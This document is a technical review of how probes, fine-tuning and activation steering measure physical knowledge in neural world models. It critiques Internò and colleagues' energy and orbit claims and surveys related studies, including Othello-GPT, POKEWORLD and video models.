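Ê = Σ (w₁ρ + w₂P + w₃vₓ + w₄v_y + b) ΔV.

With w₂ = 1.5 and the rest zero, Ê is exactly the current energy. The same weights work for the supernova and the supergiant, as long as the sum uses the true volume of each cell, which matters for the supergiant because its cells get much larger with distance from the star's centre. The only exception would be if the researchers had first transformed the pressure nonlinearly, for instance by taking its logarithm.

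This probe would not be perfect, because the target is the energy at the next snapshot, but it would probably be very good. If the energy of the turbulent layer fell tenfold over the 100 intervals of a simulation, by the same percentage in each, the current energy would differ from the next by only about 2.3%. The linear probe on the network's activations is off by 36.9%.

So a fair baseline would very likely beat the probe on activations by a wide margin. Unlike gravitational force, the energy requires no nonlinear computation, so even a good score would show only that the activations retained the pressure.

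### Do better forecasters give better readouts?

Internò and colleagues claim that the linear probe succeeds only when the network predicts well, in line with their error bound. Their results for the four networks are the main test of this:

| Network | Turbulent layer: prediction error | Turbulent layer: probe MAPE (%) | Red supergiant: prediction error | Red supergiant: probe MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
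| UNetConvNext | 0.20 | 36.9 | 0.02 | 18.2 |
| Classic U-Net | 0.26 | 42.3 | 0.09 | 25.6 |
| FNO | 0.49 | 76.0 | 0.05 | 95.1 |
| TFNO | 0.58 | 89.7 | 0.04 | 92.5 |

The claim holds perfectly on the turbulent layer, where the probe's error rises with the prediction error, but it fails on the supergiant. There, the FNO and the TFNO predict about twice as well as the classic U-Net, but the probe's error is above 90% for both and only 25.6% for the U-Net. An error above 90% is hardly better than the 100% a probe would get by always answering zero.

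The FNO is also a counterexample when we compare its results on the two simulations. Its prediction error is about ten times lower on the supergiant than on the turbulent layer, but its probe does worse on the supergiant.

In both systems, the U-Nets have probe errors below 43% and the Fourier networks have errors of at least 76%. On the turbulent layer, the U-Nets also forecast better, so the gap could come from either the type of network or the quality of its forecasts. On the supergiant, the two explanations can be separated, and the probe error follows the type of network.

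One possible reason is the choice of layer. Internò and colleagues probed the narrow middle layer of the U-Nets but the last block of the Fourier networks, and on orbits the choice of layer made a large difference. Another layer of the FNO might have given a far better score. If so, a failed probe may only reflect the layer chosen and can't be used to judge the whole network.

The prediction error is an average over five fields, while the energy depends only on pressure, so the FNO could predict the supergiant's density and velocities well and its pressure badly. That would help defend the claim, and it is plausible because Ohana and colleagues found that errors on the turbulent layer were concentrated in the pressure. But even if pressure accounted for the whole error on the supergiant, the pressure error could be at most five times the average, or 0.25. The classic U-Net's average error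 on the turbulent layer was about the same, and the probe's error there was 42%, not 95%.

The error bound offers no way out either, because its curvature term is zero for this energy.

The ranking of the networks on the supergiant differs somewhat between the two papers. In Ohana and colleagues' tests, both Fourier networks beat both U-Nets, and UNetConvNext came last with an error of 0.080. Internò and colleagues report an error of 0.02 for it, the lowest of the four. Training time may explain the difference, since Ohana and colleagues stopped every run after 12 hours, when UNetConvNext had gone through the data only five times. In both papers, though, the Fourier networks predict the supergiant better than the classic U-Net.

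### The recovered energy formulas

For the turbulent layer, symbolic regression on the probe's outputs gave E ≈ 1.48P, within 2% of the correct 1.5P. Internò and colleagues present this as recovering a physical law with high precision.

A probe with an error of 37% can still yield a constant that is almost exactly right, because fitting one constant averages over all the predictions. If half of them were 37% too high and the other half 37% too low, the best constant could still be 1.5. The value 1.48 shows that the probe's predictions have roughly the right size on average, which ridge regression ensures by fitting them to the true energies. The constant therefore comes from the labels, and the network did not need to encode it, because it can forecast pressure without multiplying it by 1.5.

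The supergiant formula is more interesting:

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv_r²,

where ρ is the density and v_r is the speed of the gas towards or away from the centre of the star. Internò and colleagues describe the second term as a correction for the kinetic energy of convection, which the network developed spontaneously. They argue that the term is valid because ρv² has the same units as pressure.

The ρv_r² term is wrong even though its units match, because internal energy excludes the kinetic energy of the flow, so the correct coefficient is zero. The matching units are not very surprising, since Internò and colleagues set the search to penalise formulas with inconsistent units very heavily.

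The error from the extra term depends on how fast the gas moves. In gas that moves radially at the speed of sound, ρv_r² is about 1.67P, so the formula gives 1.45P + 0.70P = 2.15P, which is 43% too high. At about 27% of the speed of sound, ρv_r² is 0.12P and the formula gives the correct value, 1.50P. So if most of the gas moves at around that speed, the second term may only compensate for a coefficient on pressure that is slightly too low.

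There is another possibility, which is that the target was not the internal energy at all. The supergiant dataset includes a field called "energy". Ohana and colleagues define the total energy of the gas as

1.5P + 0.5ρv²,

which looks a lot like the recovered formula. If Internò and colleagues used this field for their labels, the kinetic term belongs there, and the formula is a fair approximation. For radial flow at the speed of sound, it would be only 8% too low. But then the term came from the labels, like the constant 1.5, and the paper names the wrong target. Radiation can't explain the term. Goldberg, Jiang and Bildsten (2021), in *Numerical Simulations of Convective 3-Dimensional Red Supergiant Envelopes*, included the pressure of radiation as well as that of gas in the original simulations. The energy of radiation would add a term that depends on temperature, not one in ρv².

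### The supernova dispute

On the supernova simulation, the linear probe had an error of 140%, worse than always predicting zero, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true energy. Symbolic regression produced E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2), which does not resemble E = 1.5P. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18.3% and raised the correlation to 0.71.

Internò and colleagues take the networks' bad predictions of the supernova as evidence that the networks never learned its physics, and think the linear probe correctly shows this. In their view, fine-tuning then overwrote the networks and made them appear to have learned it.

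This is partly right. In The Well's standard set-up, fine-tuning can adjust 15 to 20 million weights in these networks, so the 18.3% doesn't measure what they learned from self-supervised training.

But the result shows only that a network can learn to predict the energy from 74 labelled simulations, not that the original network lacked the physics. Learning this is unsurprising, since the energy is 1.5 times the sum of one of the network's inputs. Testing whether the earlier training contributed anything would require training the same network from random weights on the same labels. If it also reached 18%, the earlier training was irrelevant to this task. If it did much worse, the original network had learned something useful. Internò and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they measured how fine-tuning changes a network's activations only for orbits.

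Their phrase for what fine-tuning did, "hallucinating competence", is also misleading, because the fine-tuned network does predict the energy of simulations it was not fitted to, though not especially well. A correlation of 0.71 leaves at least half of the variance unexplained. The average error was 18.3%, with a margin of 18.5, so the error varied greatly. Since a percentage error can't be negative, it must have been small in many cases and very large in a few.

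The network may not be using the pressure. Every simulation starts with the same explosion energy in a cloud of the same average density, and the blast wave grows with time. A fine-tuned network could estimate the age of the explosion from the size of the blast and output the average energy for that age. The time-dependent probe could do something similar with its offsets, yet its error was 93%, which counts against this explanation. However, Polymathic AI lists uneven intervals between snapshots, from 100 to 10,000 years, so the same step may correspond to different ages in different simulations.

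Poor forecasting is also unlikely to explain why the linear probe failed on the supernova. The networks' prediction errors there were between 0.30 and 0.40. The FNO and the TFNO had higher errors on the turbulent layer (0.49 and 0.58), yet the linear probe still reached correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 there. In the supernova results, Internò and colleagues also single out the TFNO as the best performer for their symbolic regression, although UNetConvNext had the lowest prediction error.

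The percentage error may exaggerate the failure, because it gives extra weight to late snapshots, when the gas has cooled and its total energy is lower. The correlation doesn't have this problem and is also low, so the probe did fail. Both this probe and the MLP probe, which had an error of 125.5%, failed to recover a sum that was available in the input, so the probed layer probably did not keep the total pressure in an accessible form. It may not have to, because other connections in a U-Net bypass this narrow layer.

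A more direct test needs no probe. The networks already forecast the pressure in every cell, so one could add up those forecasts, multiply by 1.5 and compare the result with the true energy at the next snapshot. If the result were accurate, the network would have forecast the energy correctly and the linear probe would have failed to detect it. If it were as wrong as the probe's output, Internò and colleagues would have much better grounds for saying that the network had failed.

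## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A linear probe can miss a quantity that the model forecasts correctly, as may have happened with the supernova's energy. A probe can also recover a quantity that has no effect on the forecasts. Researchers test whether a model uses a quantity by changing the model's activations and observing the effect on its forecasts, or by checking whether the forecasts vary with the quantity as they should under the laws of physics. Neither Internò and colleagues nor Vafa and colleagues report such a test on the orbit transformer, but other teams have run them on models of games, videos and simulated objects.

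### How decodability and use come apart

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is a force and n is an unrelated quantity. The linear probe h₁ − h₂ recovers the force perfectly. But if the later layers use only h₂, the force has no effect on the forecast. The probe would score the same if they also used h₁, because fitting a probe doesn't involve the later layers.

One way to test whether the model uses what a probe can read is steering, which means pushing the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the forecast changes. Another is to remove that direction from the activations and see whether the forecast gets worse.

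Pushing activations along a probe's weights and removing the probe's direction can both mislead. In the example, a change in the force moves the activations along (1, 0), but the probe's weights point along (1, −1). Pushing along the weights therefore also changes h₂, which changes the forecast even though the forecast never depended on the force. Removing the probe's direction turns both activations into s/2 + n. This also changes the forecast, and it doesn't remove the force, which a new probe can still recover with an R² of 0.2.

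Removal became a standard test with amnesic probing, a 2021 method for language models by Elazar and colleagues. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their main finding, that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the property matters to the model's task. It adds that a removal should be complete and should spare unrelated information. The removal in the example leaves some of the property behind and also removes unrelated information.

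Comparing the effect of removing a probe's direction with that of removing random directions is a partial safeguard. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) did this for networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes could read many features of the task, but removing the probes' directions had little effect, or about the same effect as removing random ones.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar result for nesting depth. On the harder tests, removing the depth information did not lower accuracy, although a probe's output had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. But further interventions suggested that the network's attention mechanism used the directions that carry this information, so a model may use information even when removing it has no effect on the output.

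*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what a network uses. It studied networks that count objects in images, and replaced some of their activations with those from another image. Replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. Probes recovered the count accurately from final-layer activations, but replacing those did not change the answer.

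### The Othello board

The board game Othello provides an early example of both the problem and a good test. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes probes trained to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations of Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. MLP probes got only 1.7% to 4.6% wrong in the deeper layers, so the network seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

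*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes had done poorly because of the choice of labels. Its linear probes for black and white were right on at most 75.0% of squares. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the pieces at random would score roughly the same, since about half of the board is empty over an average game. Relabelling each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent raised the accuracy to 99.6%. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has, and a linear probe can't combine the two in this way.

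They then tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. In 1,000 positions, they pushed the activations along the probe's direction for one square, for instance from "yours" to "mine", and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a piece instead reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

This test is demanding because a random change to the network's activations, though it might also alter the predictions, would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular altered board. So the network did use its encoding of the board, although a linear probe for colour had suggested that it barely had one.

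The model may not use the board for everything. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model also uses a simpler method there. Pushing the activations still worked in those positions, with 0.112 errors on average. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks mostly distinguish boards by which moves are legal, but this is compatible with the results above because it concerns what the networks do after fine-tuning.

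### Hidden physics in POKEWORLD

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, measured readability and use in the same models of a physical system. In their simulated world, POKEWORLD, a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The objects all look identical, but their mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k vary from one episode to the next. The object's velocity v follows

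m dv/dt = f_c − γmv + f_w,

where f_c is the force from the finger and f_w the force from the walls. The finger's force has size kd^(3/2), apart from some damping, where d is the overlap between finger and object.

Each parameter affects a different part of the motion. Drag makes a gliding object slow down as |v(t)| = |v(0)|e^(−γt), whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a given push changes the velocity. Stiffness mostly affects the height and duration of the force peak when the finger and object collide, and hardly affects where the object goes.

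Tan and colleagues trained small JEPAs, with about five million weights, on 4,000 episodes. Every model received images and the commands sent to the finger, and learned to predict its own representation of the scene 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. The models differed in whether they also received the finger's motion and touch readings and whether they had to predict them.

A low probe score could mean that the observations don't reveal the parameter, so Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to estimate each parameter directly from the observations. They used its R² as a reference for how well the parameter can be recovered. They then fitted linear probes to the models' frozen activations. The table gives R² for periods when the finger is touching the object, and mass and stiffness are on a logarithmic scale.

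| Extra inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Finger motion and touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| None | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| None | Finger motion and touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Finger motion and touch | Finger motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
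| Recovery reference with all inputs | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

A probe can't read stiffness from the model that receives touch as an input but doesn't have to predict it. When the model does have to predict touch, R² for stiffness is between 0.43 and 0.50, even if the model never receives touch as an input. R² also depends on how much weight training gives to predicting touch during contact. As Tan and colleagues lowered that weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, R² fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

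Their explanation is convincing. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average outcome given what its activations contain, so encoding a parameter helps only if the parameter changes that average. Stiffness barely changes the images but strongly changes the touch readings.

The recovery reference is useful, but models can score above it. When Tan and colleagues trained a model to output the parameters directly, the R² for stiffness reached 0.92, compared with the reference of 0.78. With images and actions only, the reference for stiffness was −0.03, yet the image-only model that predicted touch reached 0.43. The reference network had received only the object's path from the images, while the world model's images also showed the finger.

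Part of the study was repeated on recordings of real robots, with force at the wrist in place of touch. Force could not be read from a model that received it but predicted only images (R² of −0.16). It could be read from a model that also predicted force (R² of 0.88). But an untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91, so the current force was already readable before training, and training to predict force only preserved it. Predicting force without receiving it also failed here, although it had worked in the simulation.

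### Do the forecasts follow the physics?

To measure use, Tan and colleagues compared how strongly a forecast and the true outcome depend on a parameter. Let ŷ be the forecast of some quantity, such as how far the object will travel, y the true outcome and θ the parameter. They fitted one linear regression to ŷ and another to y, controlling for the current state and the other parameters, and divided the two slopes:

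S = β(ŷ on θ) / β(y on θ).

If an extra unit of drag shortens the true glide by 10 centimetres and the forecast glide by 5, S is 0.5. S is 0 if the forecast doesn't depend on drag, and negative if the model forecasts longer glides for higher drag.

Drag is easiest to see when an object glides freely. On pure glides, the recovery reference was 0.99. The linear probe on the model with all inputs and targets did much better on these glides than during contact, but still fell well short of the reference. However, the glides that the same model forecast over 16 steps got shorter with drag at almost exactly the right rate, with a slope ratio of 1.04. The forecast glides were too short overall, which the ratio doesn't measure.

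The model therefore used information related to drag that a linear probe only partly recovered. But it may not have represented drag as a parameter. The history of a glide shows the object slowing down, and a model that simply continued this slowing would also have a slope ratio near 1. In another test, the finger pushed the object and then withdrew, so the recent history showed contact instead of a glide. In that test, this type of model had a slope ratio between −0.06 and −0.01 across three training runs.

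Tan and colleagues also tried to make the parameters more readable by adding training targets that depend linearly on each one, such as the change in the logarithm of a gliding object's speed. A probe could then read drag almost perfectly on glides, but the model forecast longer glides for higher drag, when they should be shorter.

The next table compares this model with a baseline and with a model that received the true parameters. All three received the object's position and velocity.

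| | Baseline | Extra targets | True parameters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: probe R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass: slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness: probe R² | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness: slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag: probe R² | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag: slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

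The extra targets made drag much more readable but hardly changed the forecasts after release. Even the model that received the true drag had a slope ratio of only 0.55, so a low ratio doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

A better slope ratio doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. For the effect of a push on objects of different mass, the three models had relative squared errors between 0.65 and 0.72, worse than the 0.51 from always predicting the average effect. When Tan and colleagues froze the baseline and trained a new output network specifically on the effect of a push, the error fell to 0.19. The slope ratio for mass was still only 0.06, so the forecasts were fairly accurate even though they barely varied with mass.

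These tests of use still rely partly on probes. The models predict representations, so Tan and colleagues used a linear probe for position to turn each prediction into a distance. A small probe error that varied with drag or mass would distort the slope ratio. The stiffness results avoid this problem because the models predict the force peak directly.

### Physics inside video models

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed much larger networks, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos. They used pairs of videos, one physically possible and the other showing something impossible, such as an object vanishing.

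In V-JEPA 2, linear probes could barely tell the two apart in the early layers, where their accuracy was around 50%. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller versions. Probing only the last layer would have underestimated what these networks encode.

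Joseph and colleagues then used simulated videos of a moving ball. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read direction only from about a third of the way through the model. At that depth, individual neurons respond most strongly to particular directions, which together cover the full circle. Direction also takes up many dimensions. After fitting a probe, they removed the dimensions it used from the activations and fitted another, and they could repeat this until they had found about 40 to 50 independent features, or up to 80 near the output.

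The directions that encode motion and those that encode plausibility are nearly orthogonal, with average angles between 69 and 83 degrees. Chance would produce such angles, since a random direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions makes an angle of about 69 degrees with a random 128-dimensional subspace. The angles therefore don't justify Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that the network does not reuse its representation of motion to judge plausibility. Plausibility could also be a nonlinear function of motion. For example, detecting that a ball has reversed course requires comparing its direction of travel at two moments, and the result of that comparison can lie along a new direction in the activations.

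Their interventions show how the network produces these representations. In the layers where direction becomes readable, they stopped the network from attending to nearby patches of the video:

| Blocked attention | Direction, R² | Plausibility, accuracy (%) | Ordinary image classification, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
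| Nearby in both, over shorter ranges | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Local attention matters for both direction and plausibility, and much less for classifying still images. Blocking attention in time reduced performance on plausibility almost to chance but left direction largely readable. The combined block did more damage to direction.

Joseph and colleagues also steered the direction of motion. Adjusting the activations along one probe's direction had little effect, so they adjusted them along 20 probes' directions. A separate probe, fitted to other videos, then gave a direction of motion about 12 degrees from the target on average, compared with 83 degrees before. This shows that they had found most of the representation of motion direction that a probe can read. But they measured the outcome with another probe instead of the network's own predictions, so we can't tell whether the network uses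 that representation to predict anything.

### Interventions that prove little

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, provides a clearer case of this problem. Alam fitted a probe for impossible events to the sixth layer of a small VideoMAE, pushed that layer's activations along the probe's weights, and used the same probe to score the result. If the probe's weights are w, a push of size α changes its output by exactly

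w · (αw/‖w‖) = α‖w‖.

A large enough push must therefore make the probe classify every video as impossible, whether or not the rest of the network uses the direction. Alam also found that pushes in later layers had no effect and took this as evidence that the physics is localised. But the probe was on the sixth layer, which later layers cannot influence, so it could not have detected any change.

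*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) measured the predictions of two models that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS is a transformer that predicts images as sequences of tokens, and DIAMOND generates each image by removing noise. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, while probes on an untrained model failed completely. But in IRIS, most of this information was present before the transformer, since probes on the part that turns images into tokens scored 0.83.

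For IRIS on Breakout, Zhang pushed the activations of the transformer's sixth layer along the probes' directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Larger pushes produced larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

The correlation is very weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Zhang measured change with the KL divergence. For small changes, this grows roughly with the square of the push in any direction that affects the output. For evenly spaced pushes starting from zero, the correlation between the size of the push and its square is 0.97. Random directions might well have given the same result, but Zhang doesn't report testing them. The test also didn't check whether the predicted ball or paddle moved the right way, unlike the Othello test, which did this kind of check with legal moves.

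At the largest push shown, the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball's directions did. The model's predictions are therefore much more sensitive to some directions than to others, though this doesn't establish that the paddle's position is the reason for the difference.

### Steering that changes the output

Steering changes the output of some physical models in the expected way. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) tested three video generators that start from random noise. The researchers took 52 starting points from which a ball normally rolls left, and pushed the activations along a probe's direction for rightward motion. The ball then rolled right in 45%, 35% and 31% of cases for the three generators. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction never made the ball roll right.

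The opposite push often damaged the video. In the worst case, only 33% of the balls still clearly rolled left. Damage alone is therefore unlikely to explain the successes, although a random push of equal size would have been a better control.

Kneifl and colleagues could steer only this one quantity, and only with a separate vector for each patch of the video. Probes on averaged activations recovered speed and gravity accurately, but steering with averaged directions either did nothing or ruined the video. The object occupies so few patches that a single averaged vector mostly alters the background.

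In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) steered Walrus, a large transformer trained on The Well, which Internò and colleagues also used. They found a direction without fitting a probe, by subtracting the average activations for smooth flows from those for flows with vortices. Adding this direction to the activations created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it smoothed a swirling one.

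Creating vortices is more convincing than keeping a flow smooth, because Walrus predicts changes from one step to the next, and an intervention that set those changes to zero would also keep the flow smooth. But Fear and colleagues leave open whether the steered flows are physically valid. In one test, subtracting the direction should have flattened the vortex's pressure pattern but inverted it. Walrus may therefore use a feature for rotation and still produce steered forecasts that violate the laws of fluids.

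A mismatch between probe results and a model's outputs can also be mistaken for unused knowledge. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that linear probes inside a video generator could identify physically impossible videos with about 81% accuracy, even though such generators produce impossible videos. Probes on the compressed videos that the generator receives were right only half the time.

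In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) questions this kind of comparison. These generators compute a running estimate of the finished output from the same activations, so probes may do better on the activations only because they are easier to read than the estimate. Ghorbani tuned probes equally carefully on both in models that generate body movements. For balance and flight, adding a layer's activations to the estimate then raised R² by at most 0.01, although one model's layers added about 0.08 early in the process. Ghorbani also found that a single fixed nonlinear step made plausibility readable in a video model's compressed input, where linear probes had missed it.

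### What this means for the orbit dispute

Internò and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the orbit model uses force to predict positions. The model might instead fit an ellipse to the past positions, in which case altering the encoded force would not change its forecasts.

The failed probe on the supernova is also weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the relevant physics. The linear probe for black and white pieces failed even though the network used the board state, and the probe for drag did only moderately well even though the model's glide forecasts followed drag closely.

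Vafa and colleagues' tests don't show what the original model uses either, because they measure how fine-tuned copies of it extrapolate. Intervening on the original model's activations would test this directly. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), a study of transformers trained on simple oscillators, provides a suitable standard, which is that changing an intermediate quantity in the activations should change the output by the amount that the proposed method predicts. For the orbit model, one could double the encoded force at a single step. If the model uses the force to calculate the next position, that position should shift towards the star by as much as the extra force would bend the path. The model's bins are too coarse to show this shift for most planets when positions are a week apart, but with six months between positions, the shift is about seven bins for a planet 10 AU from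 a star like the Sun. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction should not produce the same shift.

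## How to compare the methods fairly

Doubling the encoded force would show whether the orbit model uses force in its forecasts, but not why a linear probe and a fine-tuned copy of the model give such different results for force. Explaining the difference requires an experiment in which the two methods differ only in what the researcher trains. In the comparison by Internò and colleagues, the methods also differed in their labels and probably in their target.

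### Which method suits which claim

To show that a model encodes force, a researcher has to freeze the model and fit a probe, because fine-tuning changes the model and the resulting score doesn't describe the original. Showing that the model uses force requires either changing the encoded force and checking that the forecast changes correctly, or measuring how closely the forecasts follow the force, as Tan and colleagues did with their slope ratio.

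Fine-tuning is a suitable way to test whether pretraining helps a model *learn* about force. The test compares a pretrained model with an untrained model of the same design after both learn from the same labels. In the Othello tests of Vafa and colleagues, for example, a pretrained transformer learned to judge whether black has more tiles along the edge with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 96.7% without pretraining. Pretraining removed most of the errors, but the transformer could reach most of its accuracy without it.

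### What a fair comparison requires

Every method should learn from the same labelled examples, with the target in the same units. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from the data rather than the method. The number of systems matters as well as the number of labels, because a probe can't learn how force depends on the star's mass from a single orbit, even with a thousand labelled positions.

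The researcher also has to choose the layer, the ridge penalty, the learning rate and the number of training steps without using the final test systems, and should put about equal effort into tuning each method. For an out-of-distribution test, this requires a separate set of unfamiliar systems for choosing the settings. The stars in the orbit model's training data have 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, so the researcher could choose the settings on stars of 5 to 6 solar masses and score every method on stars of 7 to 10. It would be worth checking that the model still forecasts well for such heavy stars.

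All data from a trajectory should go in the same set, whether training, validation or test. When training world models for robot control in *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) split short clips at random, so overlapping clips from one episode could end up in both the training and the validation data. They did keep episodes separate when fitting their probes.

A raw-input baseline shows how well a probe can do without the network, provided that the baseline has the same structure as the main probe. An MLP probe needs an MLP baseline, and a probe that shares its weights across a grid needs a baseline that does the same. The baseline also needs access to the same information. The orbit model's activations can contain information from a planet's whole history, but a single position contains no information about the star's mass. A linear baseline could instead receive the last 384 positions,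 which at two coordinates each give it 768 inputs, as many as a linear probe has on one layer of the orbit model.

An untrained network of the same architecture shows how much the architecture alone contributes. The orbit model needs two versions of this control. In a fully random network, each of the 7,000 coordinate bins has a random vector, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. A pretrained model could beat this network just by learning the order of the bins. A harder control would keep the trained bin vectors and randomise only the layers above them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* used this control with the language model ELMo. Probes identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy from ELMo's first trained layer and 95.7% from a random one, so most of the accuracy did not depend on training that layer.

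The target should be a nonlinear function of the input. If it is linear, as internal energy was for the turbulent gas layer, a linear probe tests only whether the network has retained its input. For orbits, a good target would be the magnitude of the planet's acceleration, which doesn't depend on the planet's own mass. Taking its logarithm would keep the planets closest to their stars from dominating the error.

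Each result needs several random seeds, and it matters what the seeds vary. In the ELMo experiments, the first layer gave higher accuracy with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%), and the second layer did with another (97.48% against 97.38%). Zeng and colleagues report planning results for six seeds, but these vary only the test episodes, and each method has one trained model per task. Tan and colleagues trained each of their main models three times, which is a better check that a difference isn't due to one lucky training run.

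If the comparison includes formulas, researchers should run the same symbolic regression on every method's predictions, with the same variables, operators, length limit and error measure. Copying a formula from another study, as Internò and colleagues did, doesn't meet this requirement. They should also run the regression on the true values as a control.

### How many labels

Even when every method uses identical labels, a score at one dataset size depends on both what the model provides and what the probe learns from the labels. Zeng and colleagues partly separated the two by varying the number of labels. They fitted linear probes for the physical state of a robot arm and a cube to two frozen models, LeWorldModel and PhyLatent, which adds several training signals to LeWorldModel.

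| Share of labels used | LeWorldModel, R² | PhyLatent, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.268 | 0.610 |
| 5% | 0.633 | 0.836 |
| 10% | 0.694 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.727 | 0.866 |
| 100% | 0.744 | 0.874 |

The experiment used at most 12,000 samples, 70% of them for fitting, so 1% of the fitting data is about 84 examples. A researcher with only those 84 labels would conclude that LeWorldModel barely encodes the state, but with all 8,400 would conclude that it encodes most of it. The gap between the models also shrinks from 0.34 to 0.13 when all the labels are used. Part of the poor result at 1% comes from the probe, which has to fit 192 weights for each quantity from about 84 examples.

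PhyLatent does better with 5% of the labels than LeWorldModel does with all of them, but this comparison doesn't count the labels PhyLatent had already used in training. It was also trained to predict positions and other physical quantities supplied by the simulator, across more than a million clips. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues treat the probe as a measure of decodability, not as independent validation. The comparison therefore can't show that self-supervised training taught PhyLatent the physics. With all the labels, nearly all of PhyLatent's advantage comes from the position and orientation of the robot's gripper, where its R² is 0.982 and LeWorldModel's is 0.654. For the cube, the scores are 0.789 and 0.779.

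The ranking of two representations can reverse as the number of labelled examples grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label is 1 if a fixed but unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the string itself. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time and d is 100, a predictor that uses the copy is right 90% of the time from the start, whereas one that uses the string does little better than chance until it has about 100 examples. It can then identify the subset and make no further mistakes.

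The same could happen with two layers of an orbit model. A layer with a rough estimate of the force would do better with few labels, but a layer with exact coordinates could do better with many if the probe is nonlinear. A large label budget can therefore favour the layer that has computed less of the physics.

Rankings also changed with the number of fine-tuning examples in Vafa and colleagues' Othello tests. The transformer had the highest R-IB of the five pretrained networks with 10 examples, but came third with 500, behind Mamba and Mamba-2.

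### Scoring the whole learning curve

Description length turns a learning curve into a single number. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a model's activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make the message short. The total is

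L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* calls this the online code.

For example, suppose we have 1,000 labels, each marking whether the force on a planet is above or below the median, and the blocks end at 10, 100 and 1,000 labels. On model A, the probe's average loss is 0.4 bits per label after 10 labels and 0.2 after 100. On model B, it is 0.9 after 10 labels and 0.2 after 100. Model C contains no information about force, so the loss stays at 1 bit per label.

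| | Labels 1–10 | Labels 11–100 | Labels 101–1,000 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 36 | 180 | 226 |
| Model B | 10 | 81 | 180 | 271 |
| Model C | 10 | 90 | 900 | 1,000 |

Probes fitted to 100 labels are equally good on A and B, so testing them would not distinguish the two. The description length is longer for B because its probe needed more labels to become equally good. An actual force is continuous, so the probe would have to output a bell curve instead of two probabilities, and each halving of its typical error would save one bit per label.

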